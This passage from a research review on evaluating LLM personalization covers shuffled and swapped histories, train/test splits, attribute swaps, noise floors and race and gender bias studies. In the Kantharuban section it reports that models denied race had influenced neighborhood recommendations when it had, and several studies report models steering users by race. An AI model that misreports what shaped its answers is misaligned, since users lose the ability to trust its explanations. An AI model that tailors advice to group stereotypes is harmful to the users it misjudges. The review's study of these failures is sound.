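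Like a stranger's history, shuffled ratings can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. On Coat, the ridge regression's error was 0.914 with real ratings and 1.129 with shuffled ones, a difference of 0.215. Predicting the user's average gave an error of 0.991, so knowing which coats the person liked reduced the error by only 0.077. The other 0.138 of the difference came from fitting false preferences.

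The test has another weakness, which Gupta acknowledges. A model could pass by learning what makes a coat popular, because a person's real ratings reveal which coats almost everyone likes and shuffled ratings don't. An additional analysis partly addresses this by using 60 other people's ratings to estimate which attributes are generally popular. Combining that estimate with a user's tendency to rate high or low gave an error of 0.962 and put 56.9% of pairs in the right order. Adding the user's own leanings toward particular attributes improved these figures to 0.858 and 66.1%. The histories therefore contained tastes that general popularity couldn't explain, but this analysis doesn't show whether the language models used them.

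Systems that store notes instead of the original record may lose some of this information. Gupta had Qwen write notes about each Coat history using Mem0, an open-source memory system. Predictions from the notes were better than predictions with no history, but their errors were higher than with the ratings themselves, by 0.084 for Qwen and 0.149 for Phi. Replacing the ratings with notes lost more than half of the advantage that real ratings had over shuffled ones. A developer who compared the notes only with no history would have missed this loss.

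### A stranger with the same demographics

None of these controls separates personal taste from a guess about the user's group. Shuffling someone's ratings would remove a preference for women's coats over men's, but that preference may reveal little more than their gender. A user with similar preferences may or may not belong to the same group. To test this directly, we would replace a person's history with that of someone who has the same demographics but was not chosen for similar preferences. In our example, we would give the model Marta's history and ask it to predict Ana's ratings.

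No published study appears to have run this test. LaMP has no demographic data, and Gupta didn't use any. Ahn and colleagues reassigned survey predictions to other participants but didn't match them on demographics, so their test can't show whether the predictions captured the person or only their demographic group.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that supply demographics and personal history separately. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to predict which store a customer would choose from several with different delivery options. It was right 42.8% of the time with no information about the customer, and 42.4% with a basic profile that included age, education, membership status and preferred delivery method. With seven of the customer's own earlier choices, accuracy rose to 52.4%. Giving the model the same example choices for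 every customer also helped, but less. The customer's own choices therefore helped beyond showing the model what such choices look like, and the gain probably didn't come from a demographic guess, since the profile didn't help. But the shared examples weren't matched to each customer, and a demographically similar customer's choices might have closed some of the gap.

In the twin survey, however, people's own answers did not improve accuracy. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis by Florès in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with up to 500 of the person's own answers. But real gains may not show up in accuracy, and the sample was too small to rule out an improvement in correlation.

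A demographically matched swap would also need a demographic-only baseline, because the added error would again combine the loss of the user's own information with the harm from someone else's. In the first example about mortgages, a model that had learned each woman's taste would miss Ana's rating by 5 points and Marta's by 2. If we swapped their histories, it would predict 85 for Ana and 40 for Marta, missing by 40 and 43. A guess based only on their demographic group would miss each rating by 19. The swap therefore raises the average error by 38 points, but using each woman's taste instead of the group guess lowers it by only 15.5.

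Predicting a user's tastes by copying a random group member's tastes gives about twice the squared error of predicting the group average. If a model learns tastes well, replacing the user's history with a random group member's would therefore roughly double the apparent value of personal information. Choosing someone with opposite tastes would exaggerate that value even more.

The twin survey would suit this test because its participants answered largely the same questions. Swapping two people's histories would hardly change the topics, so composites wouldn't be needed. Researchers could compare predictions based on a person's own answers, a demographic match's answers, a random participant's answers, and demographics alone. If the match's answers worked as well as the person's own and better than a random participant's, the model would be relying on what members of the group have in common.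 If the person's own answers beat both the match's answers and the demographic-only baseline, the model would have learned something about that person that their listed demographics don't reveal.

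## Does personalization work for users who were not in the training data?

A model may have learned the users in its training data and still be unable to learn anyone else. In Romanova and colleagues' news task, most of the advantage of using a person's own history disappeared when the model was tested on people it had not trained on. Whether a test can detect this depends on how researchers split their data between training and testing, and three splits are common.

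| Split | What the model can use in the test | What a gain can show |
|---|---|---|
| New items from known users | Population, group, and whatever it learned about these users in training | It learned something about these users, which may not carry over to anyone else |
| New users without a history | Population and group | What it learned about people in general, or about groups, carries over to strangers |
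| New users with a short history | Population, group, and a few of the person's own choices | It can learn a new person, provided that it beats the population and group guesses |

Suppose a developer trains a model on Ana's ratings but not on Marta's. With the first split, the model predicts how Ana will rate a new response. Its weights may contain her preference for short answers, which doesn't help it predict Marta's ratings. With the second split, the model receives Marta's age, gender and degree, or nothing at all, so it can only guess from her group or the population. With the third, it receives eight of Marta's ratings and predicts the ninth.

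Only the third split tests whether a system can learn a new person. A gain for known users may still be useful if the developer keeps retraining the model on their data. A failure on the second split provides no evidence about whether a model can learn individuals.

### A demographic description as a name tag

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, compared the first two splits on the same data. They combined five datasets in which Americans had rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The texts were tweets, Reddit comments, emails and chatbot conversations. Together, the datasets contain 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators.

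For each task, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict a particular annotator's rating. One version of the model received only the text. The others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds to detect small differences.

For new texts rated by known annotators, the four attributes improved predictions in all five tasks. The ID improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. In Fleisig and colleagues' experiment, an ID slightly raised the error, so its value depends on the data and the model. In these five tasks, the typical annotator had contributed about 30 ratings to the training data, except in the safety task, where the typical number was more than 200.

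For annotators who were absent from training, neither the attributes nor the ID helped noticeably. The model had never seen the new ID numbers, so they couldn't have helped. But if women in their fifties judged offensiveness differently from men in their twenties, the model could have learned this from the attributes of the annotators it trained on and applied it to new ones.

To find out what the model had learned from the attributes, Orlikowski and colleagues compared known annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set with those who had the most common combinations. In the sentiment data, for example, 86 annotators were white women in their fifties with some college education or an associate's degree, but only one was a Black woman in her seventies with a graduate degree. The attributes helped most with the unique annotators and brought no consistent or substantial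 gain for those with the most common combinations.

The description of the Black woman in her seventies therefore identified her. The model could learn how she rates texts from her training ratings and apply this whenever the same description came up. The description shared by 86 people couldn't identify any of them, so the model could only learn from it what they had in common, which hardly helped. Most of the apparent gain from demographics therefore came from memorizing individuals. A model that learns this way would also predict that the next Black woman in her seventies with a graduate degree rates texts like the woman in the training data.

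Orlikowski and colleagues mention that the experiences of people with rare combinations of demographic attributes may affect their ratings more. The test on new annotators can't rule this out, because a new annotator with a unique combination has no match in the training data. But the simpler explanation is that the model uses rare combinations to identify individual annotators, since an ID with no demographic content worked even better.

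The result for new annotators doesn't show that demographics are useless either. In four of the five tasks, the model learned from 86 to 354 annotators, which is few for detecting weak group effects. Cai and Zafarani found a small gain for new annotators in one of their four setups.

### A shared part and a personal part

The large gain from the ID may partly reflect rating habits, which don't help predict choices between two responses. Eldagla and colleagues looked for personal preferences in such choices. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, builds on one that Bose, Xiong and colleagues introduced in *LoRe* (2025).

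Both methods start from an existing reward model, which represents each response as a list of 4,096 numbers. From these numbers, the method learns to compute a few scores, s₁ to s_K, which are the same for all users. One score might rise with length and another with confidence, although nothing labels them. Users differ only in how much weight they give to each score:

reward for user u = w_u1 × s₁ + … + w_uK × s_K

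Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into the shared term, w̄, and the personal deviation, δ_u:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Suppose the only score is 1 for a long response and −1 for a short one. The shared weight is 0.2, Ana's deviation is −0.7 and Marta's is +0.6, so Ana's weight is −0.5 and Marta's is 0.8. By the logistic formula for reward models, Ana chooses the long response 27% of the time and Marta 83%. If we set both deviations to zero, the model predicts 60% for each. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it would need a second score that rewards brevity to represent Ana.

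The first test used new items from known users, 200 participants in Community Alignment with a median of 225 comparisons each. The starting reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices, and the full method about 67.0%. But the personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, less than a tenth of a percentage point. The whole improvement came from w̄, a better estimate of what these participants liked in general.

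Removing the method's penalty on large deviations, which might have kept them too small to matter, made no difference. Neither did restricting the test to users with at least 200 or 250 comparisons. In a wrong-user control on both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another user chosen at random.

Eldagla and colleagues then tested new users with a short history. They learned the scores and the shared weights from 140 users, froze both, and fitted only a deviation for each of 60 new users.

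| Comparisons from each new user | Starting reward model | Shared weights only | Shared weights plus the user's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting to the new users never improved accuracy. With 5 or 10 comparisons it lowered accuracy by about a point, probably because the deviations fitted noise. The adapted model still beat the starting reward model by 1.6 to 2.5 points, so comparing only those two models would have made personalization seem to work for new users.

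### Could the method have found personal preferences?

Eldagla and colleagues planted personal preferences in the data, as Zheng and colleagues had done, to check that their method could have found such preferences. This kind of test is called a positive control.

The first control used 60 invented users with different likes and dislikes, who all judged the same pool of responses. In 37% of the response pairs, at least two users preferred different responses. One set of weights shared by all users correctly predicted 52% of the choices on new prompts, while each user's own weights predicted 91%.

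The second control used PRISM's real responses. The researchers divided users into two groups with opposite preferences about one quality, planted those preferences in the numbers that represent the responses, and gave each user 15 comparisons. Accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted preferences to 0.83 with them. So having too few comparisons per person can't be the only reason the real data showed no benefit, at least for preferences as strong and simple as the planted ones.

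Real preferences may be much harder to find than the one planted in the second control. That control had only two types of user, so everyone's comparisons helped the method learn the same division. The planted preference was also strong, at half the typical distance between two responses in the 4,096-dimensional space. If that distance were spread evenly over all dimensions, its component in any one direction would typically be 1/64 of the total, and the planted preference would be about 32 times as large as that component. This comparison is rough because real distances aren't spread evenly. The only other strength tested was eight times greater, so we don't know how weak a preference the method could detect. Planting preferences of several strengths, as Zheng and colleagues did, would help to answer this.

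The method could also miss other kinds of preferences. It gives each user fixed weights, but Ana may want short answers about mortgages and long ones about history, and a single weight on length would average the two. The starting reward model learned to predict what people in general prefer, so its 4,096 numbers may leave out details where people differ. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker or differently encoded preferences could exist in the data. Even among their invented users, the method matched only about half to the right preferences.

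Higashi's results for faces and art also show that people have tastes a model can learn from a few judgments, so the null result is better evidence about this method and these two datasets than about people.

### Studies that report gains for new users

Other studies have reported gains with the third split. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on new participants from PRISM and on new people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, using simulated users from PersonalLLM as the new users.

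Two further studies give a language model some of the user's past choices in its prompt. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) had a language model guess the reasons for a user's choices and keep the guesses that led to correct predictions. The model turned these into a persona, and the system then added the user's most informative choices as examples. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) used invented users to train a small model to adapt its responses to a few choices.

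The table compares each personalized system with a starting model, which was not trained on the study's preference data, and a shared model, which was trained on many users' preferences but receives no information about who is asking. Figures are accuracy in percent, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of comparisons won against the starting model.

| New users | Choices per user | Starting model | Shared model | Personalized system |
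|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues: 643 people from PRISM | About 4 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 71.0 |
| Bose and colleagues: 20 people judging summaries | 50 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| Dong and colleagues: simulated users | 30 | – | 74 | 83 |
| Ryan and colleagues: 378 people from PRISM | Often 5–15 | 54.4 | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| Singh and colleagues: invented personas | 8 | 50.0 | 72.4 | 82.6 |

LoRe's ten-point lead over the shared model on PRISM, after only four choices per person, is unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code released with the paper. The code stored the preferred response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected response reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could pick the preferred response by its formatting. When they corrected the error, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than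 the starting reward model.

According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with LoRe's creators indicates that the error affected the published accuracies. How much it affected them is unclear, since the published 71% is far below 98%. Testing on new users can't expose an error like this, because the brackets reveal the rejected response for new users too.

It is also unclear whether the error affected the results on summaries. LoRe's lead there was smaller in any case. It beat the shared model by 6.2 points with 100 comparisons from each training user, but by only 2.4 points with 150, mainly because the shared model had improved.

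Dong and colleagues report the clearest success. The best method they tested for new users, Group Preference Optimization, trains a small network on many users to predict a person's choices from a few examples. With 30 choices from a new user, it came within two points of a reward model trained on that user's full data. Using the reward model of the most similar training user did no better than the shared model, so Group Preference Optimization did more than find a close match among the training users.

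However, these users are simulated with reward models, whose preferences are always consistent and can differ sharply from one model to another. One of the eight original users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. Five real people who judged Reddit summaries agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, which leaves much less to gain from personalization. For those five, who were all in the training data, Group Preference Optimization was right 59% of the time and the shared model 64%. Another personalized method reached 68%, so there may have been individual preferences to learn. Dong and colleagues did not test any method on new real users.

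Ryan and colleagues did, and they also included a demographic-only baseline. With the largest of their three models, accuracy was 53.9% with demographics, slightly below the 54.4% with no information. The best version of their method reached 57.8%. They conclude that past interactions are more useful than demographics. But with the smallest model, demographics did better, at 55.0% against 52.2%, and with the middle one the difference was within the margin of error.

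The gain with the largest model came from the examples of past choices, since the persona alone gave only 53.8%. A model may learn from such examples what PRISM's participants generally like. To rule this out, Ryan and colleagues would have needed to test the method with another user's choices.

A wrong-user control tested the personas themselves. In 56% of cases, a language model judged that a persona matched what the user had said they wanted from an assistant, compared with about 46% for a random user. The personas therefore contained some information about the person, but it added little to the predictions. The shared model scored 63.5% without personas and 64.0% with them, a difference well within the margin of error. Its training data included the test users' earlier choices but didn't identify who had made them.

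Singh and colleagues also asked real people to judge the responses. Fifty participants first made a few choices between responses, then compared personalized answers with another model's answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the personalized answer to the starting model's answer 68.2% of the time, and to the answer from a model fine-tuned on example responses 72.3% of the time.

Neither alternative had been trained on preferences, and such training can improve answers for everyone. On the invented personas, a shared model with ordinary preference training beat the starting model 72.4% of the time without any information about the user. A win rate of 68.2% among real people therefore doesn't require personalization. The personalized model beat the starting model even more often on those personas, but Singh and colleagues had generated them from an age, a gender and a location. The model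 may have learned to infer these traits from a few choices and then answer as it would for a typical member of the group.

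## What happens when only the demographic attribute is changed?

An attribute swap, which changes only the group attribute, is the most direct way to test whether that attribute affects the output. Economists have long used the same design to study hiring, by sending employers identical résumés under different names.

### The steps of a swap

Suppose that Ana asks how a fixed-rate mortgage works, and we want to know whether her gender affects the answer.

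1. Write a prompt with her question, her stated preference for short answers and one demographic cue, "I am a 34-year-old woman."
2. Copy the prompt and change only the cue, to "I am a 34-year-old man."
3. Run both prompts and measure how much the outputs differ, for example in length or in the product they recommend.
4. Run each prompt again without changing it, and measure how much its two outputs differ.
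5. Do the same for many questions, then compare the averages:

attribute effect = average difference after the swap − average difference after a rerun

The fourth step matters because a model's word choice is partly random. If the two versions differ by 24 words on average, but two runs of the same version differ by 21, the cue accounts for only about 3 words. Researchers call the difference between runs of the same version the noise floor.

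This subtraction applies to differences without a sign. If we instead ask whether men get longer answers than women on average, random differences in opposite directions cancel, so there is nothing to subtract. We can still use the reruns to estimate how far the average can drift from zero by chance. However, a signed average can miss real effects, because it is zero if the word "man" lengthens half the answers and shortens the other half by the same amount.

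### How much changes anyway

The noise floor, which is how often a model's output changes when its input doesn't, can be high. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a clinical AI agent whose action differed between identical runs in 8.7% of pairs. The rate ranged from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, ran 500 cases twice at that setting to measure the noise floor.

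Averages over many answers are more stable than individual answers. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), rerunning the unaltered prompts changed average results by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, while the influences being tested changed them by 12 to 18 points.

Swapping a demographic attribute changes the prompt's wording, and models react to almost any change of wording. Rerunning the same prompt doesn't account for this, so Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, recommend a stricter baseline in which the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence instead. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and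 writing style on treatment decisions. With a baseline of paraphrases that changed about as much text as the swaps, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

Equal rates of change don't prove that gender has no effect. Rewording might flip some decisions toward treatment and others away from it, while changing "man" to "woman" flips just as many, all away from it. Women would then get less treatment. Yang and colleagues therefore also test the direction of the change. This test found a clear gender bias when a model had to work out people's occupations from short biographies, so the stricter baseline doesn't hide every effect. They also recommend comparing the probabilities a model gives to its answers, because the probability of "yes" can fall from 95% to 85% without changing the answer.

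### When should the answer change?

Whether a change in the model's answer is a fault depends on the request. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and sorted them into three classes.

| Class | Pairs | Example | Desired result of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions | Same advice and tone |
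| Dependent | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers | Different answer |
| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Either is acceptable |

For the filmmakers, the model fails if its answer stays the same. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels involve judgment. Researchers should settle them before seeing the outputs.

The user's intention matters too. Someone who adds "keep in mind, I am Black" to a question about universities probably wants the model to use that fact, but someone whose message only implies their race may not.

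### University and neighborhood recommendations

Kantharuban and colleagues tested this distinction on seven models from 2024. They generated about 120,000 requests for university or neighborhood recommendations, varying details such as budgets and test scores. Some requests stated the user's race, some implied it through dialect or references to associated activities and organizations, and some gave no indication. The main measure was the share of people of the user's race in the recommended places:

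mean share = sum of the shares in the recommended places / number of recommended places

If a model recommends three neighborhoods to a Black user, and their populations are 10%, 20% and 60% Black, the mean share is 30%.

Stating a race raised the mean share considerably for every group except White users. Mentioning activities and organizations associated with a race had a smaller but consistently significant effect, while dialect had a minimal effect that was only sometimes significant. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they stated their race, because the default recommendations already resembled those for White users. Comparing only Black and White users wouldn't reveal this, so a swap should include a version with no cue.

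The researchers then asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations. The table shows the mean share of Black residents in the neighborhoods recommended to Black users, grouped by the model's reply.

| Model | No indication of race | Model denied an influence | Model admitted an influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
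| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 11.7% | 55.2% |

The models usually reported that race had an influence when a non-White user had stated their race, but did so at most 7.7% of the time when the user had only implied it. The denials therefore mostly concern implied race, where the effect was smaller but the user had less reason to suspect it. Not every denial was misleading, since when Black users asked GPT-4o mini about universities, the mean share after a denial was 11.2%, the same as when users gave no indication of race.

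Even when a user wants the model to consider their race, a higher mean share may not be good personalization. The neighborhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities in the study. The model was repeating a few well-known places, which is a poor response to someone with a particular budget and commute.

### Later tests

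No published study appears to have repeated this experiment on the models of late 2026. The nearest follow-up, *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026), asked seven only slightly newer models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2, to recommend zip codes in four US cities. For each group of home buyers, the researchers correlated how often a model recommended a zip code with the share of residents there who were of the buyer's race. In every city, at least one model steered Black buyers toward areas with more Black residents, and at least one steered White buyers toward areas with more White residents. Adding the same housing preferences to every buyer's prompt typically increased the number of models that steered. The results for White buyers are weaker evidence that the models reacted to race, because their default recommendations may also favor areas with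 more White residents.

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models acted as school counselors and answered multiple-choice questions about students, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4. When a prompt contained only a label, college advice was 0.42 points less ambitious for a "low-income" student than for "a student", 0.47 points more ambitious for an "affluent" student, and 0.37 points more ambitious for a Black female student.

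Across all groups, the average gap was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 points when the prompts included grades and attendance. These are averages of absolute gaps, and Adamczyk and colleagues did not subtract the gap expected from noise alone, so the remaining effect is probably smaller than 0.07. Housing preferences did not reduce the gap. Grades may have done so because they are direct evidence of what a college needs to know, whereas a wish for a safe, walkable area leaves the choice of neighborhood open.

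In medicine, Young and Matthews found no such gaps. They gave 24 configurations of 17 models pain cases in which the patient's race and sex varied, then compared the responses for each patient with those for a White man in the same case, using the same random seed. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. For pain ratings, they also showed that any difference was smaller than one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

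The evidence is weaker for opioid prescriptions because the first, smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

### One cue cannot stand for a group

Most of these tests used one or two kinds of cue and drew conclusions about a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* tests whether that is justified, using 14.8 million prompts and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. In the prompts, users ask whether to see a doctor, whether an employer is breaking the law, or what starting salary to request. The researchers chose questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender. They also asked the models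 to guess the user's race from each prompt.

| Cue for a Black user | Example | How often GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A memory note that the user is a Black male | 99.3% |
| Name | A memory note that the user is called Tyrone | 8.6–35.6%, depending on the list of names |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 9.7% |
| Dialogue history | An earlier chat by a Black user | Under 2% |

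For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue, and then correlated these changes across prompts. The average correlation was about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group, and about 0.98 between Black and White users for the same kind of cue. Which answers changed therefore depended more on the kind of cue than on the group it signalled.

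Much of the 0.98 probably comes from adding any memory note or old conversation, whoever it describes. A test should therefore compare a name with another name, or with a neutral note of the same form. The two correlations also cover somewhat different cues, because dialect, which correlated least with the other cues (about 0.49), had no White version to compare.

The two groups could have been treated differently despite a correlation of 0.98, because correlation ignores a constant gap. If a model recommended a salary $1,000 lower to every Black user, the correlation would not change. The researchers therefore also compared average outcomes. In eight of nine combinations of task and model, outcomes favoured Black users under at least one cue and White users under another, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The result for gender was the same. An audit using only one cue would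 have found a different direction for the gap than most cues did in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between 0.91 and 0.96 across six cues. These aren't directly comparable with the other study's 0.66, because they are correlations between the answers themselves, whereas the other study correlated changes from an answer given without a cue. Some symptoms call for a doctor whoever has them, so the answers correlate strongly even if each cue has a different effect. Benchmarks have the same problem with item means.

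The cues still led to different conclusions. Weeber and colleagues looked for gaps by age, gender and race in eight tasks, for 24 combinations. They found significant gaps in only one combination when a name appeared in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), but in 20 when the user stated the attribute. Real conversation histories, the most natural cue, produced gaps in nine. Only two of those nine showed the same pattern of differences with any other cue.

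The researchers represented each group with five conversation histories and did not control their topics, so some of the nine gaps may reflect the topics. A label gives more control, but few people introduce themselves with one. Testers would do better to use several kinds of cue, with several examples of each, and report the results for each kind separately.

### How large is a large effect?

A change that clearly exceeds the noise floor after a swap may still be trivial, or it may match a real difference between groups. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) show how to check for both, using a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and had the models answer the survey as those employees. They then changed one field in each profile and repeated the survey.

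They report the change in two ways:

d_z = average change / standard deviation of the changes

shift = average change / standard deviation of real people's scores

Dividing the average change in scores by the standard deviation of the changes gives d_z, which measures how consistent the change is. Dividing the average change by the standard deviation of real people's scores instead measures how big it is by human standards. Suppose swapping the demographic attribute raises half the simulated scores by 0.08 points and the other half by 0.12, and real people's scores have a standard deviation of 1. The average change is 0.1 and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.02, so d_z is 5, which is very large. But the shift is only 0.1 standard deviations of real people's scores, which would be hard to notice.

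| Field changed | Average size of d_z | Shift | Difference between real groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 1.07 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Higher or secondary education | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.17 | 0.06 | None detected |

Rerunning the same profiles unchanged gave an average d_z of about 0.09. The 0.17 for gender is about twice that noise, so it may be weaker evidence of bias than it looks alone. Seven of the 37 models were below the noise floor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest d_z for gender, 0.40, but its shift was only 0.10.

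Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the models roughly reproduced the differences between real groups and did not exaggerate them on average. This conclusion is less certain than it looks from the table. The real managers may also have differed from other employees in age, education and years of service, which the swap held fixed. If those differences explain part of the human gap of 0.46, a shift of 0.49 from changing only the job title is too large. The human figure for education depends on 15 people with secondary education, and with so few, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.2.

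Even a shift of exactly the right size would still be a group guess, though a well-calibrated one.

### What a swap cannot show

If the output stays the same when only the demographic attribute changes, the model may be ignoring all information about the user. An assistant that gives every user the same answer would pass this test. Detecting that requires a different test, such as changing a stated preference.

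The model may also have inferred the group from the rest of the input. If Marta's history mentions her maternity leave, changing "woman" to "man" in her profile still leaves strong evidence of her gender. The answer could stay the same because the model relies more on the history than on the label. Removing every such clue would mean rewriting the history, which would change much more than one attribute.

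Stated preferences can also be clues. In the small ChatGPT study by Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, four political opinions were enough to shift the model's answers to unrelated questions along party lines. Changing only a party label while keeping those opinions fixed might have little effect, because the opinions already indicate the party.

The answer may also stay the same because the model didn't detect the cue. GPT-5.2 rarely guessed a user's race from an earlier conversation, so an unchanged answer after swapping conversations may be weak evidence of how it treats users whose race it has identified. Asking the model to guess the attribute is a useful check, though its guess may not reflect what it used when it wrote the original answer.

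If the output changes, the cause may be wording that comes with the demographic cue. In the study of 14.8 million prompts, OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, but dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in any other model's. The model was apparently reacting to the grammar and vocabulary. In the same study, the reading difficulty of the prompt predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model. The different answers may be just as unfair to users who write in that dialect, but the remedy is different if the model never inferred a race.

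Names also carry other associations, such as social class or age. *EQUITRIAGE* includes a control that replaces a name with another from the same race and gender, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If this changes as many decisions as using a name from a different group, the audit has measured sensitivity to names. A separate swap keeps "Keisha" and changes only the stated gender, but the unusual combination may itself affect the output.

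### Training a model to ignore the swap

Developers can also use swaps in training, by rewarding a model for treating both versions alike. Demir and colleagues first show why ordinary training can make the problem worse. They had a reward model score the same responses under two prompts that differed only in race or gender. It gave higher scores under the "white" prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the "male" prompt in 73.8%.

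The preference for the white prompt over the black one varied with the response. Responses that the model had written for a white user scored 0.331 points higher under the white prompt, while those written for a black user scored only 0.153 points higher. A constant preference would do no harm, because the training method compares only responses to the same prompt. The uneven preference, however, gave each response an advantage of about 0.09 points (half the difference between the two figures) under the prompt it was written for. Training on these scores teaches a model to tailor its answers to race even when race is irrelevant.

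The best remedy tested takes a response written for a man, changes the gendered words, and scores it under the woman's prompt alongside the responses written for her. Training then penalises any gap between the average scores of the two groups of responses. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way became almost as helpful as with ordinary training, and its answers to the two versions of the prompt differed less. But the differences were still larger than before training, because the method only slowed their growth.

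This method also misses much of the problem. Two answers can get the same score while giving different advice, such as a cheap local college for one student and a prestigious one for another. The results also depend on the type of test. An alternative method that matched the model's word choices across the two prompts did well on yes/no and multiple-choice tests, but in longer answers the model inserted remarks about the user's race or gender. The word swap changes only "black", "white" and a list of gendered words and titles, not names or implied cues, so a model trained this way might stop reacting to the word "woman" but still react to the name "Ana".

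## Does evidence about the individual overrule the group guess?

Following psychology, Zhong and colleagues define stereotyping as applying a group's typical traits to someone regardless of the evidence about that person. Researchers can test for this with a conflict test, in which they choose users whose preferences contradict their group's typical preferences and check which the model follows. If most women with Ana's background like long answers but Ana has asked for short ones, a long answer suggests that the model followed the group guess. An attribute swap can't fully test for stereotyping, because it leaves the evidence about the person unchanged.

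### Crossing the attribute with the preference

One long answer proves little, since the model may give everyone long answers. A better design keeps or swaps the demographic attribute and keeps or reverses the preference, which makes four versions of the same request. The table gives invented average lengths, in words, for a model that associates women with long answers.

| Illustrative figures | Wants short answers | Wants long answers | Change when the preference is reversed |
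|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 260 | 300 | 40 |
| Man | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| Change when the attribute is swapped | 140 | 60 | |

Three numbers summarise the table:

preference effect = (40 + 120) / 2 = 80 words

attribute effect = (140 + 60) / 2 = 100 words

interaction = 40 − 120 = −80 words

The interaction is the difference between the preference's effect for women and its effect for men. Here the model adjusts to a woman's preference only a third as much as to a man's. If the interaction were zero, the model would adjust equally to both.

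Two of the four users contradict the stereotype: the woman who wants short answers (260 words) and the man who wants long ones (240). The 20-word difference between them is the attribute effect minus the preference effect, so its sign shows which is stronger. The 180-word difference between the two users who fit the stereotype is the sum of the two effects. An evaluation that includes only users who fit the stereotype therefore can't separate the effects, and a model that relies on stereotypes may appear to personalize very well.

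When a user has stated a clear and relevant preference, the attribute effect should be close to zero. With weaker evidence, some reliance on the group is reasonable, and the shrinkage rule gives the right amount.

### Users who don't fit

Most published tests cover only some of the four cells. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares typical and untypical users in a benchmark of 1,000 simulated people. GPT-5 wrote preferences for each persona, some stereotypical for that background, some contrary to the stereotype and some neutral. The users mostly reveal these preferences in passing, for instance in an email they want the model to improve. The model being tested then has to find or write the answer that suits them.

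Averaged over OpenAI models such as GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, accuracy was 48.9% for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for anti-stereotypical ones. Random guessing on the four-option multiple-choice version would give 25%. Accuracy was about 7 points higher than for neutral preferences when the stereotype was right and about 9 points lower when it was wrong. We would expect this pattern from a model that partly relies on group guesses.

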